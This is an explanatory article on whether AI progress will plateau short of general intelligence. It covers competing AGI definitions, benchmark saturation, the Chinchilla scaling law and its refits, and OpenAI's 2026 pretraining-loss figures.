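# Capability plateaus in AI: whether progress will stop short of general intelligence, and what strong but non-general AI would mean for the economy

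## What counts as a capability plateau

A capability plateau is a lasting period in which the best AI systems stop gaining new abilities, or gain them far more slowly than before. People have argued for years about whether one is near, and especially whether it will arrive before machines can do most of the thinking that people do for a living. The answer matters because companies have committed hundreds of billions of dollars to data centres in the expectation that abilities will keep rising. Several commentators confidently declared a plateau between 2022 and 2025, but faster progress followed. Plateaus are hard to identify partly because people use the word for several different situations, some of which have little bearing on what AI will eventually be able to do.

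### How current models are made

The debate concerns general-purpose models, which are programs that learn patterns from very large amounts of data and can then write, translate, program, answer questions or operate a computer. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field with contributions from more than 100 experts, describes how developers build them.

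Pretraining comes first and takes the most computation. Developers feed billions or trillions of examples to a neural network, a large web of simple numerical units. A language model has to predict the next piece of text, and whenever it predicts badly, the training program slightly adjusts the strength of the connections between units. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with wide knowledge but no particular purpose.

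In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, the model attempts tasks and the developer rewards the attempts that succeed. People sometimes judge the attempts, but in mathematics and programming a computer can often do so, which lets developers give the model plenty of practice at low cost.

Inference compute is the computation a trained model uses when someone runs it. Starting with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers trained models to write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. This uses more compute per question and gives much better answers to hard ones. Developers can therefore improve models through pretraining, reinforcement learning or longer reasoning, and one of these can stop producing gains while another continues to.

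Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Bengio and colleagues warn that scores often overstate practical usefulness, partly because real work is messier than a test and partly because some models have been trained on the questions.

### General intelligence and narrow skill

There is no generally accepted definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). In 2018, OpenAI defined it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) instead requires an AGI to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores systems from 0 to 100% using the kinds of test that psychologists give people. *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, lists four incompatible definitions in current use. One is from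 François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI puzzles and cares most about how efficiently a system learns something new.

Whether a system counts as general can depend on which definition is used. A system that proves new theorems but cannot remember last week's conversation would fail Hendrycks's test, however good its mathematics. That test requires parity across the full range of human abilities, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) stresses. The same system might pass OpenAI's test if forgetting did little to hurt its performance in most jobs. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects the human standard altogether, arguing that human cognition is not general either.

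Here, general intelligence means the ability to learn and do nearly all the cognitive work that people do. A machine can meet this definition without doing physical labour, being conscious, or beating the best human at anything. "Nearly all" is vague, and probably has to be. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said that for him personally AGI was there, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker NVIDIA, said it had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) noted that neither man had named a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists.

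An AI system's level of skill is separate from its breadth of skill. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), gives the pocket calculator as an example of a machine that is superhuman but narrow. The best chess programs play far better than any person but can't write a letter, and they could keep improving at chess for a century without getting closer to general intelligence. So AI might keep improving and stay narrow, or become general and then level off. Some definitions combine the two ideas. In *Advanced AI possible futures*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, a plateau means that AI "settles into useful but narrow applications without achieving general intelligence". It seems better to ask separately whether AI will stop improving and whether it will become general.

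Breadth can also come from outside the model. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that a language model that plays mediocre chess can play superb chess if it has internet access and downloads a chess engine. Similarly, on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar environments that come without instructions, the same model, Astra, scored 62.7% in the testers' standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. A claim that ability has stopped rising therefore has to apply to the whole system, including its tools.

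### What a plateau is not

A plateau differs from a slowdown in degree. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a paper for the OECD by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), gives rough figures for both. If progress stalls, the best systems of mid-2030 succeed half the time at software tasks that take a human expert four hours, compared with two days if progress only slows. The appliedAI Institute uses a similar standard in *Preparing for the Age of AI*, where a plateau means marginal improvement over 36 months. In August 2026 it gave this a probability of 5%. A few quiet months between model releases do not count as a plateau, and evidence that gains are shrinking does not show that they are about to end.

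Then there is the benchmark that has run out of room. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when nobody can statistically tell the top models apart and their scores are close to the highest that the test seems to allow. They take the gap between the best score, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅, and divide it by the standard error of that gap:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, and S = exp(−R²)

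The index S runs from near 0, for models that are clearly separate, to 1, for models that are indistinguishable. The standard error depends on the number of questions, but the researchers use the square root of that number so that very large tests do not look misleadingly precise. Suppose a test has 2,500 questions, the best model scores 95% and the fifth scores 93%. The effective size is 50 and the standard error is about 4.7 points, so the two-point lead is almost meaningless. It equals about 0.42 standard errors (R), which gives an S of about 0.84, high on their scale. Of the 60 benchmarks they examined, 29 showed saturation.

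The index treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so it is also high when all the leading models cluster at, say, 30%. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation. It resembles a real plateau much more closely, because scores could still rise a lot but aren't rising. But stagnation has ended before, when a new method such as step-by-step reasoning widened the gaps between models' scores again.

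AI ability can keep rising without raising scores on a saturated test. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) found that the top five coding models scored within 1.3 points of one another on a programming benchmark but were spread over 9.1 points on graduate-level science questions. Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a very hard mathematics benchmark, which left almost no room for a higher score. Within days, as the AGI Society notes, OpenAI disclosed a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, which is work the benchmark does not score. A stronger internal model had generated the proof, and Astra had then formalised and verified it.

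A slowdown in one method can also be mistaken for a plateau. According to Hobbs and colleagues, most progress in generative AI from 2012 to 2023 came from larger models, more data and more training computation. In 2024 and 2025, developers also got gains from training models to reason and letting them reason for longer. Someone who looked only at the returns to larger pretraining runs in those years could easily have concluded that AI was levelling off.

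Slow adoption can also keep productivity statistics and company accounts flat while models improve. Bengio and colleagues report that medical systems which match human diagnosticians in research settings often need another three to five years for approval, integration and staff training before hospitals use them widely. Until then, most patients see no change, however capable the models are. Conversely, firms would keep finding uses for existing models even if capabilities stopped improving tomorrow, so the appliedAI Institute warns that a plateau in capability would not mean a plateau in impact.

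Developers or governments may also halt progress on purpose. Hobbs and colleagues count a policy-driven halt as one form of stalled progress, whereas the appliedAI Institute defines a plateau only by the speed of technical progress. The narrower definition is more useful here because a deliberate pause doesn't show what further effort would have achieved, and the people who imposed it can end it.

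### Hard limits, cost limits and delays

How long a plateau in AI progress lasts depends on its cause. A hard limit, such as a law of physics or a mathematical impossibility, is one that no feasible amount of effort can overcome. A cost limit is one that people could overcome but do not think worth the price. A temporary limit passes with time and ordinary work, as when a finished data centre waits for its power line.

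A plateau caused by expense can be mistaken for a hard limit, as airliner speeds show. Passenger aircraft got rapidly faster from 1930 to 1960, then levelled off near 500 knots, about 930 kilometres per hour. Hobbs and colleagues use this as their historical parallel for stalled AI and attribute it to the sound barrier and steeply rising drag, which suggests a hard limit. Mark Drela, a professor of aeronautics, gave fuel as the main reason in MIT School of Engineering's *Why hasn’t commercial air travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?* (2009). Airliners then cruised at 480 to 510 knots, a little slower than the 525 of the Boeing 707 in the 1960s, because flying faster burns more fuel per passenger-mile and because modern engines with large fans work best at lower speeds. Faster passenger flight was physically possible, since Concorde crossed the Atlantic at just over twice the speed of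 sound from 1976 to 2003, but physics made it expensive, and many countries banned supersonic flights over their territory because of the noise.

Concorde shows that whether a plateau has ended can depend on the measure. The speed of the fastest airliner in service rose in 1976, when Concorde began carrying passengers, and later fell back, but the aircraft that nearly everybody took got no faster. Progress in AI can likewise be judged by the strongest system that a laboratory can run at any price or by the strongest one that customers can afford. Aircraft engineers could also improve things other than speed, and they made flight cheaper during the decades when speeds were flat.

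The cost of training is an obvious possible limit on AI progress. Bengio and colleagues estimated that the computation for one of the largest training runs cost about $500 million, and projected that the next generation would cost $1–10 billion. If revenue did not keep up, companies might cut back sharply, and progress would slow even though no law of nature prevented it from continuing.

### Falling short of a line that nobody can see

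The claim that AI will stop short of general intelligence assumes that there is a threshold for it to reach. Narayanan and Kapoor deny this. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, whose builders knew they had succeeded when it exploded, and which affected the world immediately. They argue that AGI would not be obvious when it arrived and would not change anything quickly, because useful adoption takes decades.

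Narayanan and Kapoor find a problem with each way of defining AGI. A definition by economic impact, like OpenAI's, describes the state of the world rather than a machine. Whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people, which society should not and will not do, so no laboratory test of the machine could settle the question. A definition by inner workings, such as real understanding, is hard to apply because nobody knows how to observe them, and machines keep passing behavioural substitutes, of which the Turing test is the best known, without the understanding those tests were meant to detect. A definition by benchmark scores encourages developers to build for the benchmark. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people could recognise AGI only in retrospect. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, doubts even that.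 *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026) reports that he expects AGI to blend so smoothly into existing growth that nobody will find a change in the growth curve afterwards.

In September 2026, two of the most prominent people in the industry announced AGI, and the announcements settled nothing, which fits this account rather well. The account is a persuasive argument against a finishing line, but a weaker one against the idea that AI could fall short of general intelligence. Hills and mountains differ even though no exact height separates them. Similarly, we can list the kinds of cognitive work that people do and that the best systems cannot do reliably or learn to do, without defining an exact threshold for AGI. Progress stops short of general intelligence if that list stays long and hardly shrinks for many years. Narayanan and Kapoor's own distinction between capability (what a system can do) and power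 (what people allow it to do) helps decide what belongs on the list. It excludes, for example, medical experiments that the law forbids machines to perform.

What belongs on the list depends heavily on what "reliably" means. 虎嗅网 reports that Astra can work alone for 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but for only 70 minutes at 80%. Even so, entries do come off. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues published a similar list of things that most experts agreed AI could not do. It included carrying out projects of several days independently, solving mathematical problems that need new insight, doing useful household work with robots, and writing without false statements at very high reliability. By September, Astra was working alone for days at a stretch. The entry on mathematics also looked out of date, because Astra was producing proofs that a computer could check.

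In December 2026, the best systems could do at least what Astra had done three months earlier. They could solve nearly all of a mathematics benchmark designed to be too hard for AI, and learn the rules of an unfamiliar environment in fewer moves than a typical person. Astra had scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, whose tasks resemble ordinary office procedures.

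## Diminishing returns in the scaling laws

The most quantitative argument for a plateau starts from scaling laws, the fitted formulas that relate a model's loss to its size, data and training compute. Developers use them to plan expensive training runs. In every version, each further improvement requires a large multiple of the previous compute, and some writers conclude that progress must therefore stop.

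### The formula

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss at that point is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, and pretraining loss is the average of these losses over a large amount of text. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in seven would have a loss of ln 7, about 1.95. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so this model's perplexity would be 7.

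Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, popularised the formula that most researchers now use:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, the adjustable connection strengths in the network, and D is the number of training tokens. Researchers fit the five constants to the results of many training runs. The term A/N^α is the loss due to limited size, since even a perfectly trained network of N parameters cannot capture every pattern in text. The term B/D^β is the loss due to limited training data. Both terms shrink towards zero as models and datasets grow.

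The irreducible loss, E, is constant. Hoffmann and colleagues identify it with the entropy of natural text, the unpredictability that would remain even for an ideal predictor. For example, even an ideal predictor couldn't be sure which word comes after "My sister's name is". The rest of the loss, L − E, is reducible.

Their published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Chinchilla, the model they built to test their findings, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For a model of that size and training set, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Only the last two terms, which total about 0.25, can be reduced by adding parameters and data.

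Suppose a developer wants to halve the 0.25. Halving the size term takes 2^(1/0.34), or 7.7, times as many parameters. Halving the data term takes 2^(1/0.28), or 11.9, times as many tokens. Training compute C is roughly 6ND operations, so it has to grow by the product of the two, about 91 times. More generally, along the best mix of size and data,

L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

and with these constants the exponent is about −0.154. For 91 times the compute, total loss falls from 1.94 to 1.81.

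Equal reductions in loss take more compute as the loss approaches its floor. Cutting the reducible loss from 0.25 to 0.20 multiplies the compute needed by 4.3. Cutting it from 0.20 to 0.15 multiplies it again by 6.5, from 0.15 to 0.10 by 14, and from 0.10 to 0.05 by 91.

### Where the constants come from

The first widely used scaling laws came from OpenAI. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. Loss fell as compute to the power −0.050, and doubling the number of parameters cut loss by only about 5%. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) says the law was influential because it held over many orders of magnitude, so developers could train cheap models to predict how an expensive one would perform.

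Kaplan's formula set no lower limit on loss above zero, although the team knew that the trend had to level off because language is never fully predictable. Their laws for data and compute contradicted each other at around 10^12 parameters and 9 × 10^23 operations, because their recipe spent most additional compute on larger models and increased data only slowly. They conjectured that transformers might reach their best performance near that point, give or take a factor of ten. GPT-4 later used about 2 × 10^25 operations and was plainly better than its predecessors.

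Hoffmann's team at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and found that model size and training data should grow at the same rate. Its model Chinchilla beat Gopher, which was four times larger and was trained with the same compute on a quarter of the data. Later researchers traced the disagreement with Kaplan to details such as how each team counted parameters and tuned its small models. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed Hoffmann's finding.

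The constants held up less well. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original results by reading the positions and colours of dots on a published chart, then fitted the formula again. One of the lead authors confirmed that Hoffmann's fitting program had stopped too early. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 had also introduced an error of about 13% in the data term for a typical dataset.

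| Fit | Floor E | Exponents | Compute needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | none | 0.050 (compute) | about 1,000,000 times (whole loss) |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 1.69 | 0.34 and 0.28 | 91 times (reducible loss) |
| The same, unrounded | 1.6934 | 0.3392 and 0.2849 | 88 times (reducible loss) |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 0.3478 and 0.3658 | 49 times (reducible loss) |

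The gap between a million and 91 comes mostly from the floor, E. Halving Chinchilla's whole loss would bring it to 0.97, which is below E and therefore impossible however much compute is used. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found that leaving E out leads to "dramatic underestimation" of the exponents. According to the survey in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), nearly every study that omits E gets an exponent close to 0.05.

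Even assuming the loss has a floor, the compute needed to halve the reducible part is hard to estimate. The rounded Hoffmann constants and the Besiroglu constants agree on Chinchilla's total loss to within 2%, but one set puts the reducible part at 0.25 and the other at 0.16. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) searched for alternative fits to four published sets of training runs that matched the data at least as well as the standard fit. When they extrapolated these fits to 300 times the largest run's compute, the most pessimistic required between 14 and 146 times as much compute as the most optimistic to reach the same loss, depending on the dataset. So the figure of 91 is a rough guide, and extrapolating it over several halvings is risky.

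### The scaling paradox

In *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord gave the clearest statement of the argument from diminishing returns. He argued that scaling had produced remarkable systems but was, by the usual standards of computer science, a terrible way to improve anything. On Kaplan's chart, cutting the loss from 6 to 3 took a million times as much compute. If accuracy is defined as one divided by loss, the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy, whereas computer scientists rarely meet powers above 3 in practice. GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 used about 70 times as much as GPT-3. Ord told 80,000 Hours that halving the loss again would take another million-fold increase in compute, and that after that it was probably "game over".

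As an argument for a plateau, this needs four premises:

- Equal reductions in loss cost ever larger multiples of compute.
- Ability improves in step with loss.
- Better methods make training cheaper by a constant factor, without changing how steeply the cost climbs.
- Money, chips and data are finite.

*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a reader's commentary, takes Ord to be predicting that AI progress will hit a wall fairly soon unless something new turns up. Ord's essay is more cautious. It calls the scaling laws evidence of "poor but predictable scaling" and allows that practical benefits may grow much faster than loss falls.

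Reducing loss does take large increases in compute, but the million-fold figure exaggerates how large because it comes from the fit without a floor. With a floor, a 70-fold increase in compute roughly halves the reducible loss, which may help explain why each GPT generation felt like a large step. Any loss curve that approaches a floor bends on logarithmic axes, so the bend in Hoffmann's curve, which Ord took as a sign of even worse scaling, may reflect only the randomness of text.

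### Is the floor a ceiling on intelligence?

E is the true entropy of text, a floor that loss cannot fall below because text is full of names, dates and whims that no intelligence could foresee. It limits only how well anything can predict text, so it need not mark the point where AI stops improving. Kaplan and colleagues noted that adding a string of random tokens to every passage would raise a model's loss by a fixed amount without making the model less able. They concluded that distance from the floor would be a more meaningful measure than total loss, and that a small decrease in this distance might bring a significant gain in quality. A model at the floor would be very capable. For instance, it would have to get the last line of a calculation right whenever the earlier lines determined it.

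Researchers in these studies infer E from where the curve seems to be heading, without measuring the entropy of text directly, and the estimate depends partly on the method. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports a higher irreducible loss for diffusion models, which fill in masked text over several passes, than for ordinary models that write from left to right. The same text can't have two entropies, so at least some of a fitted E can come from the model rather than the text. It may include loss from difficult patterns that models of the sizes tested had not begun to learn.

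The floor also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, because the unpredictability of human writing doesn't limit how many problems a model can learn to solve.

### Does ability improve in step with loss?

Under controlled conditions, loss is a good guide to ability. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compared models of several sizes, trained with several methods for stretching limited data, and found that task results fell on a single curve when plotted against loss. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on an earlier finding that models with equal loss have equal abilities if they learned from the same data. It also cites a study in which as few as 39% of individual tasks improved predictably with scale.

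Models with lower loss usually do better on tasks, but there are exceptions. In *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026), a wide model with 64 layers reached a clearly lower training loss than a narrow one with 256 layers but did slightly worse on tasks. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) also found some pairs of models in which the one with the lower pretraining loss later performed worse. These exceptions do not overturn the general tendency, but the tendency alone is not enough to support the plateau argument. Even if loss predicted ability perfectly, the curve relating them could be steep in some places and flat in others.

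Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, show how a small gain on one measure can be a large gain on another. Suppose a model gets each step of a task right with probability p, its errors are independent, and it never corrects itself. The number of steps it can complete with success rate s is then

H = ln s / ln p

At 99% accuracy per step, the model has an even chance of finishing 69 steps. At 99.5%, it has the same chance of finishing 138, and at 99.9%, 693. On a test of single steps, the improvement from 99% to 99.9% would be less than one percentage point.

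Sinha and colleagues measured how real models break these assumptions. They gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers, then asked them to keep a running total as words arrived. Nearly all the models got the first step right. But without written reasoning, even the best model in the main comparison, Qwen3-32B, dropped below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Models also made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier mistakes. Increasing model size did not fix this, but reasoning before answering did. Larger models still kept the total correct for many more turns. GPT-5, which did reason, completed more than 2,100 steps in one turn.

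Even with compounding, doubling the length of task a model can complete would take 49 to 91 times the compute if errors per step fell in proportion to reducible loss. Ord puts the growth in training compute at fourfold a year, so each doubling would take about three years. But Sinha and colleagues cite a measured doubling time of seven months for software tasks. Either errors fell much faster than loss, or something besides pretraining was responsible for much of the gain.

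A proof published in January 2026 casts doubt on perplexity as a measure of model quality. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a transformer of a common type can confidently copy arbitrarily long stretches of one sequence of zeros and ones, there must be other strings that it copies wrongly with almost no effect on its perplexity. In a very long input, changing one bit barely alters the model's output, so the model reproduces the original string and gets the changed bit wrong. Its loss on that bit is large but bounded, so averaging over the whole string makes its contribution close to zero. The same pattern appeared in a small transformer and, with more noise, in Google's Gemma 3 4B.

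Differences in confidence can also make perplexity a misleading guide to accuracy, whatever the length of the input. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions with 70% accuracy and always gives its chosen answer a probability of 70%. Its average loss is 0.61. A second model is right 80% of the time but always 99% sure, and its loss is 0.93 because each confident mistake adds a large penalty. The less accurate model therefore has the better perplexity. Veličković and colleagues tested this on models learning to tell whether a string contains an odd number of ones. On strings of the lengths used in training, lower loss went with higher accuracy (a correlation of −0.94). On much longer strings the correlation was +0.31, and the most accurate version had one of the worst losses.

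The proof shows that such failures exist, but not how often they mislead people comparing leading models. Ability could stall while loss falls, or rise while loss stays flat. A loss curve alone therefore can't establish a ceiling on ability, especially on unfamiliar problems, which matter most for general intelligence.

Shukla (2025), in *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, tried to make the conversion anyway, using MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge and reasoning. On Shukla's curve, ten times the compute adds about 12 percentage points at 10^25 operations, 3 points at 10^26, and less than one beyond 10^27. Shukla concludes that scale alone will not lead to AGI.

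A curve anchored to two models and one benchmark is weak support for that conclusion. Shukla chose an S-shaped curve, which always flattens, and no score can exceed 100% anyway. The essay uses 0.34 as the exponent for compute, but in Hoffmann's formula that is the exponent for model size, and the exponent for compute is about 0.15. The essay also treats a score of 90% as a proxy for AGI. The curve reaches 90% at about 10^25 operations, roughly the compute that Shukla assigns to Claude 4.1, so by this standard AGI had more or less arrived in 2025. Shukla clearly does not believe that, and compares language models to a dog that can fetch the chalk but will never learn general relativity.

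### Better methods and finite budgets

Ord argued that better algorithms only lower the constant in front of the scaling law. That seems right for most recent improvements. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed well-known improvements from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it needed. Most of the improvements individually reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together they reduced it by less than a factor of ten and hardly changed the slope of the scaling law.

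By contrast, the transformer reached an easy loss target with 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, and a harder target with 29 times less. Gundlach and colleagues estimate an advantage of about 77 times at 2017 compute levels. Their models had fewer than 30 million parameters, so the larger figures are extrapolations, but the results suggest that a new method can make the curve steeper.

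A slightly steeper scaling curve can save a lot of compute. Raising the compute exponent from 0.154 to 0.178 means that halving reducible loss takes 49 times as much compute instead of 91 times. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports design changes that improve the exponent. The best looped design reduces compute by a factor of only 1.36 at 10^20 operations, but the saving grows with scale. Such discoveries are probably uncommon, since *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) notes that fitted exponents seem to depend more on the data than on architectural details.

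Constant improvements also add up if they continue. Ord's essay cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year, on top of fourfold growth in compute. Together these multiply effective compute by 12 a year, enough to halve reducible loss every 19 to 22 months. But the two may not be independent. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the algorithmic gains they could account for to methods whose advantage grows with compute, so algorithmic progress might also slow if developers stopped enlarging their training runs. This makes a plateau more plausible than Ord's separate figures suggest.

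Budgets are finite, but we can't tell from diminishing returns when they will limit scaling. That depends on supplies of data, chips and power, and on what the next improvement is worth to the people paying for it. Ord attributes the industry's enthusiasm to ample room to spend more and to the prospect that systems able to replace much of human labour could justify enormous costs. A forecast from Georgetown University's CSET, a research centre for technology policy, shows how a projection based on spending alone can fail. It projected that AI-written programs would have a pass rate of about 75% for a model with a $100 million computing budget, 80% for a billion dollars and only 90% for a trillion. Record pass rates were already higher than that, because people had found better ways to use existing models.

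## The pretraining stall of 2023–2025 and its end

Between 2023 and 2025, many people who followed AI closely came to believe that pretraining had stopped producing worthwhile gains, and some concluded that AI as a whole was levelling off. Outsiders could not check the claim about pretraining, because companies kept their loss figures secret. In November 2026 OpenAI published its figures, going back to GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. The episode is now the best documented of AI's apparent plateaus, because we can compare what people said at the time with how well OpenAI's models predicted text.

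### The claims

In March 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in the magazine Nautilus. He argued that the scaling laws were only observations, which might stop holding, and that the skill they tracked, predicting the next word, was a poor substitute for comprehension. He wanted researchers to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. The releases of ChatGPT that November and GPT-4 the following March made the essay's title look wrong.

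After GPT-4, though, the frontier did stand still for a while. GPT-4 led for roughly a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single scale of ability. Epoch AI, the research group that compiles the index, notes that no model since has led for as long. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

The best-known claims that pretraining had stalled came in November 2024. The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's next big model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Days later, Reuters reported that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left to start his own company, thought the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. In December he told a conference that pretraining as people knew it would end, because computers kept getting faster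 while the supply of internet text did not grow.

Company heads disputed the stall. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted "there is no wall". Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that scaling would probably continue, although he admitted that no theory fully explained why it worked.

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and Altman warned that it would not crush benchmarks. GPT-4.5 cost developers 30 times as much per input token as GPT-4o, the company's standard model, and many of them could not tell what justified the higher price.

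GPT-5 followed in August and replaced GPT-4.5 in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) called it "a significant leap in intelligence" and reported that it beat o3, the company's previous reasoning model, while writing 50–80% fewer tokens. But the router, which determines whether a question needs long reasoning, broke down on launch day, and Altman said this had made GPT-5 seem much less intelligent than it was. Users demanded GPT-4o back, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. Marcus called the new model overdue, overhyped and underwhelming.

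Part of the disappointment came from the name. Each earlier whole-number release had used a vastly larger pretraining run, whereas GPT-5 was a fast model, a reasoning model and a router between them. People also compared it with o3, which was four months old, rather than with GPT-4. Epoch AI found that GPT-5 improved dramatically on GPT-4, as GPT-4 had on GPT-3, on the benchmarks people cared about in each period.

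### What OpenAI's figures show

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that most modern AI techniques only harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. On this view, the quality of the predictor is the main thing to watch. Pachocki published OpenAI's measurements on 22 November 2026, hoping that companies would agree on shared safety measures, even though the figures give competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position.

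The figures are log-perplexities, or pretraining losses, so lower is better. The test material comes from OpenAI's internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). Code is more predictable than prose, which helps explain why the scores are much lower than Chinchilla's 1.94 on ordinary text. Raising e to the power of minus the score gives the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens that actually came next.

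| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the actual next token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (2022) | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | close to GPT-4 | about 40% |
| The model that began producing major new mathematics (2026) | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

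Most of these numbers appear in *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026). The change from 40% to 47% applies to every token, so its effect compounds. For a short program of 100 tokens, a score lower by 0.15 makes the whole program about three million (e^15) times more likely.

The row for GPT-5.2 comes from Mowshowitz (2026). *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reports little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. Loss began to improve again with GPT-5.3 and had fallen a long way by GPT-6.2. GPT-4.5 was the exception in the flat years, with a score similar to that of GPT-5.5, a 2026 model. Mowshowitz attributes this to GPT-4.5's size. On that reading, scaling had worked, and the model that many people took as proof of its failure was OpenAI's best predictor of text until 2026, though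 it was expensive and did not impress its users.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures on behalf of METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. They fitted a line with one bend to the scores of 13 models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. METR puts the speed-up at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

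The slower rate, 0.022 a year, averages an early drop with almost three nearly level years, so the "seven times" figure mostly reflects how flat the curve was in those years. At that rate, the total fall from 2022 to February 2026 is between 0.07 and 0.09, and the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone was 0.08. By release date, that step took a year at most, which is a rate of at least 0.08 a year. The fall in 2026 may therefore be about twice as fast as the early one, or no faster.

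### Could the curve be an artefact?

Toby Ord, whose argument about diminishing returns depends on loss curves, suspects that the way OpenAI measured its models produced this curve's shape. Mowshowitz doubts it but notes that OpenAI admits to having little test data.

Noise from the small test set could move a single model's score up or down, but noise alone is unlikely to produce a long plateau followed by successive improvements. Systematic bias is a more serious worry. Ord points out that developers now train models with more emphasis on code, so a test made of code could exaggerate recent progress. The test code also comes from OpenAI, which trains the models. If earlier OpenAI models helped write some of it, later ones might predict it unusually well.

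Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* offers some evidence against the worry about code. He measured 19 reasoning models with downloadable base models, using code, web text and a miscellaneous collection, all written after the models' training data ended. Scores on the three collections correlated strongly, and his results changed little depending on which one he used. This supports using code as a test in general, but it is weaker evidence about OpenAI, whose models are not in the sample and whose private code may be unusual.

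OpenAI was using this kind of test before 2026, so it did not invent the test to make that year's results look good. Weights & Biases reported that the GPT-4.5 team judged models by their loss on internal code because public benchmark questions often appear in training data. However, the published scores use OpenAI's current main test set, which may differ from the one that team used.

Another complication is that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer cut the same file into 5% fewer tokens, an equally good model would have the same total loss, but its loss per token would rise from 0.91 to 0.96. Unless OpenAI corrected for this, the level stretch may hide a little real progress around 2024. But the change cannot explain why loss fell in 2026 unless OpenAI switched tokenizers again.

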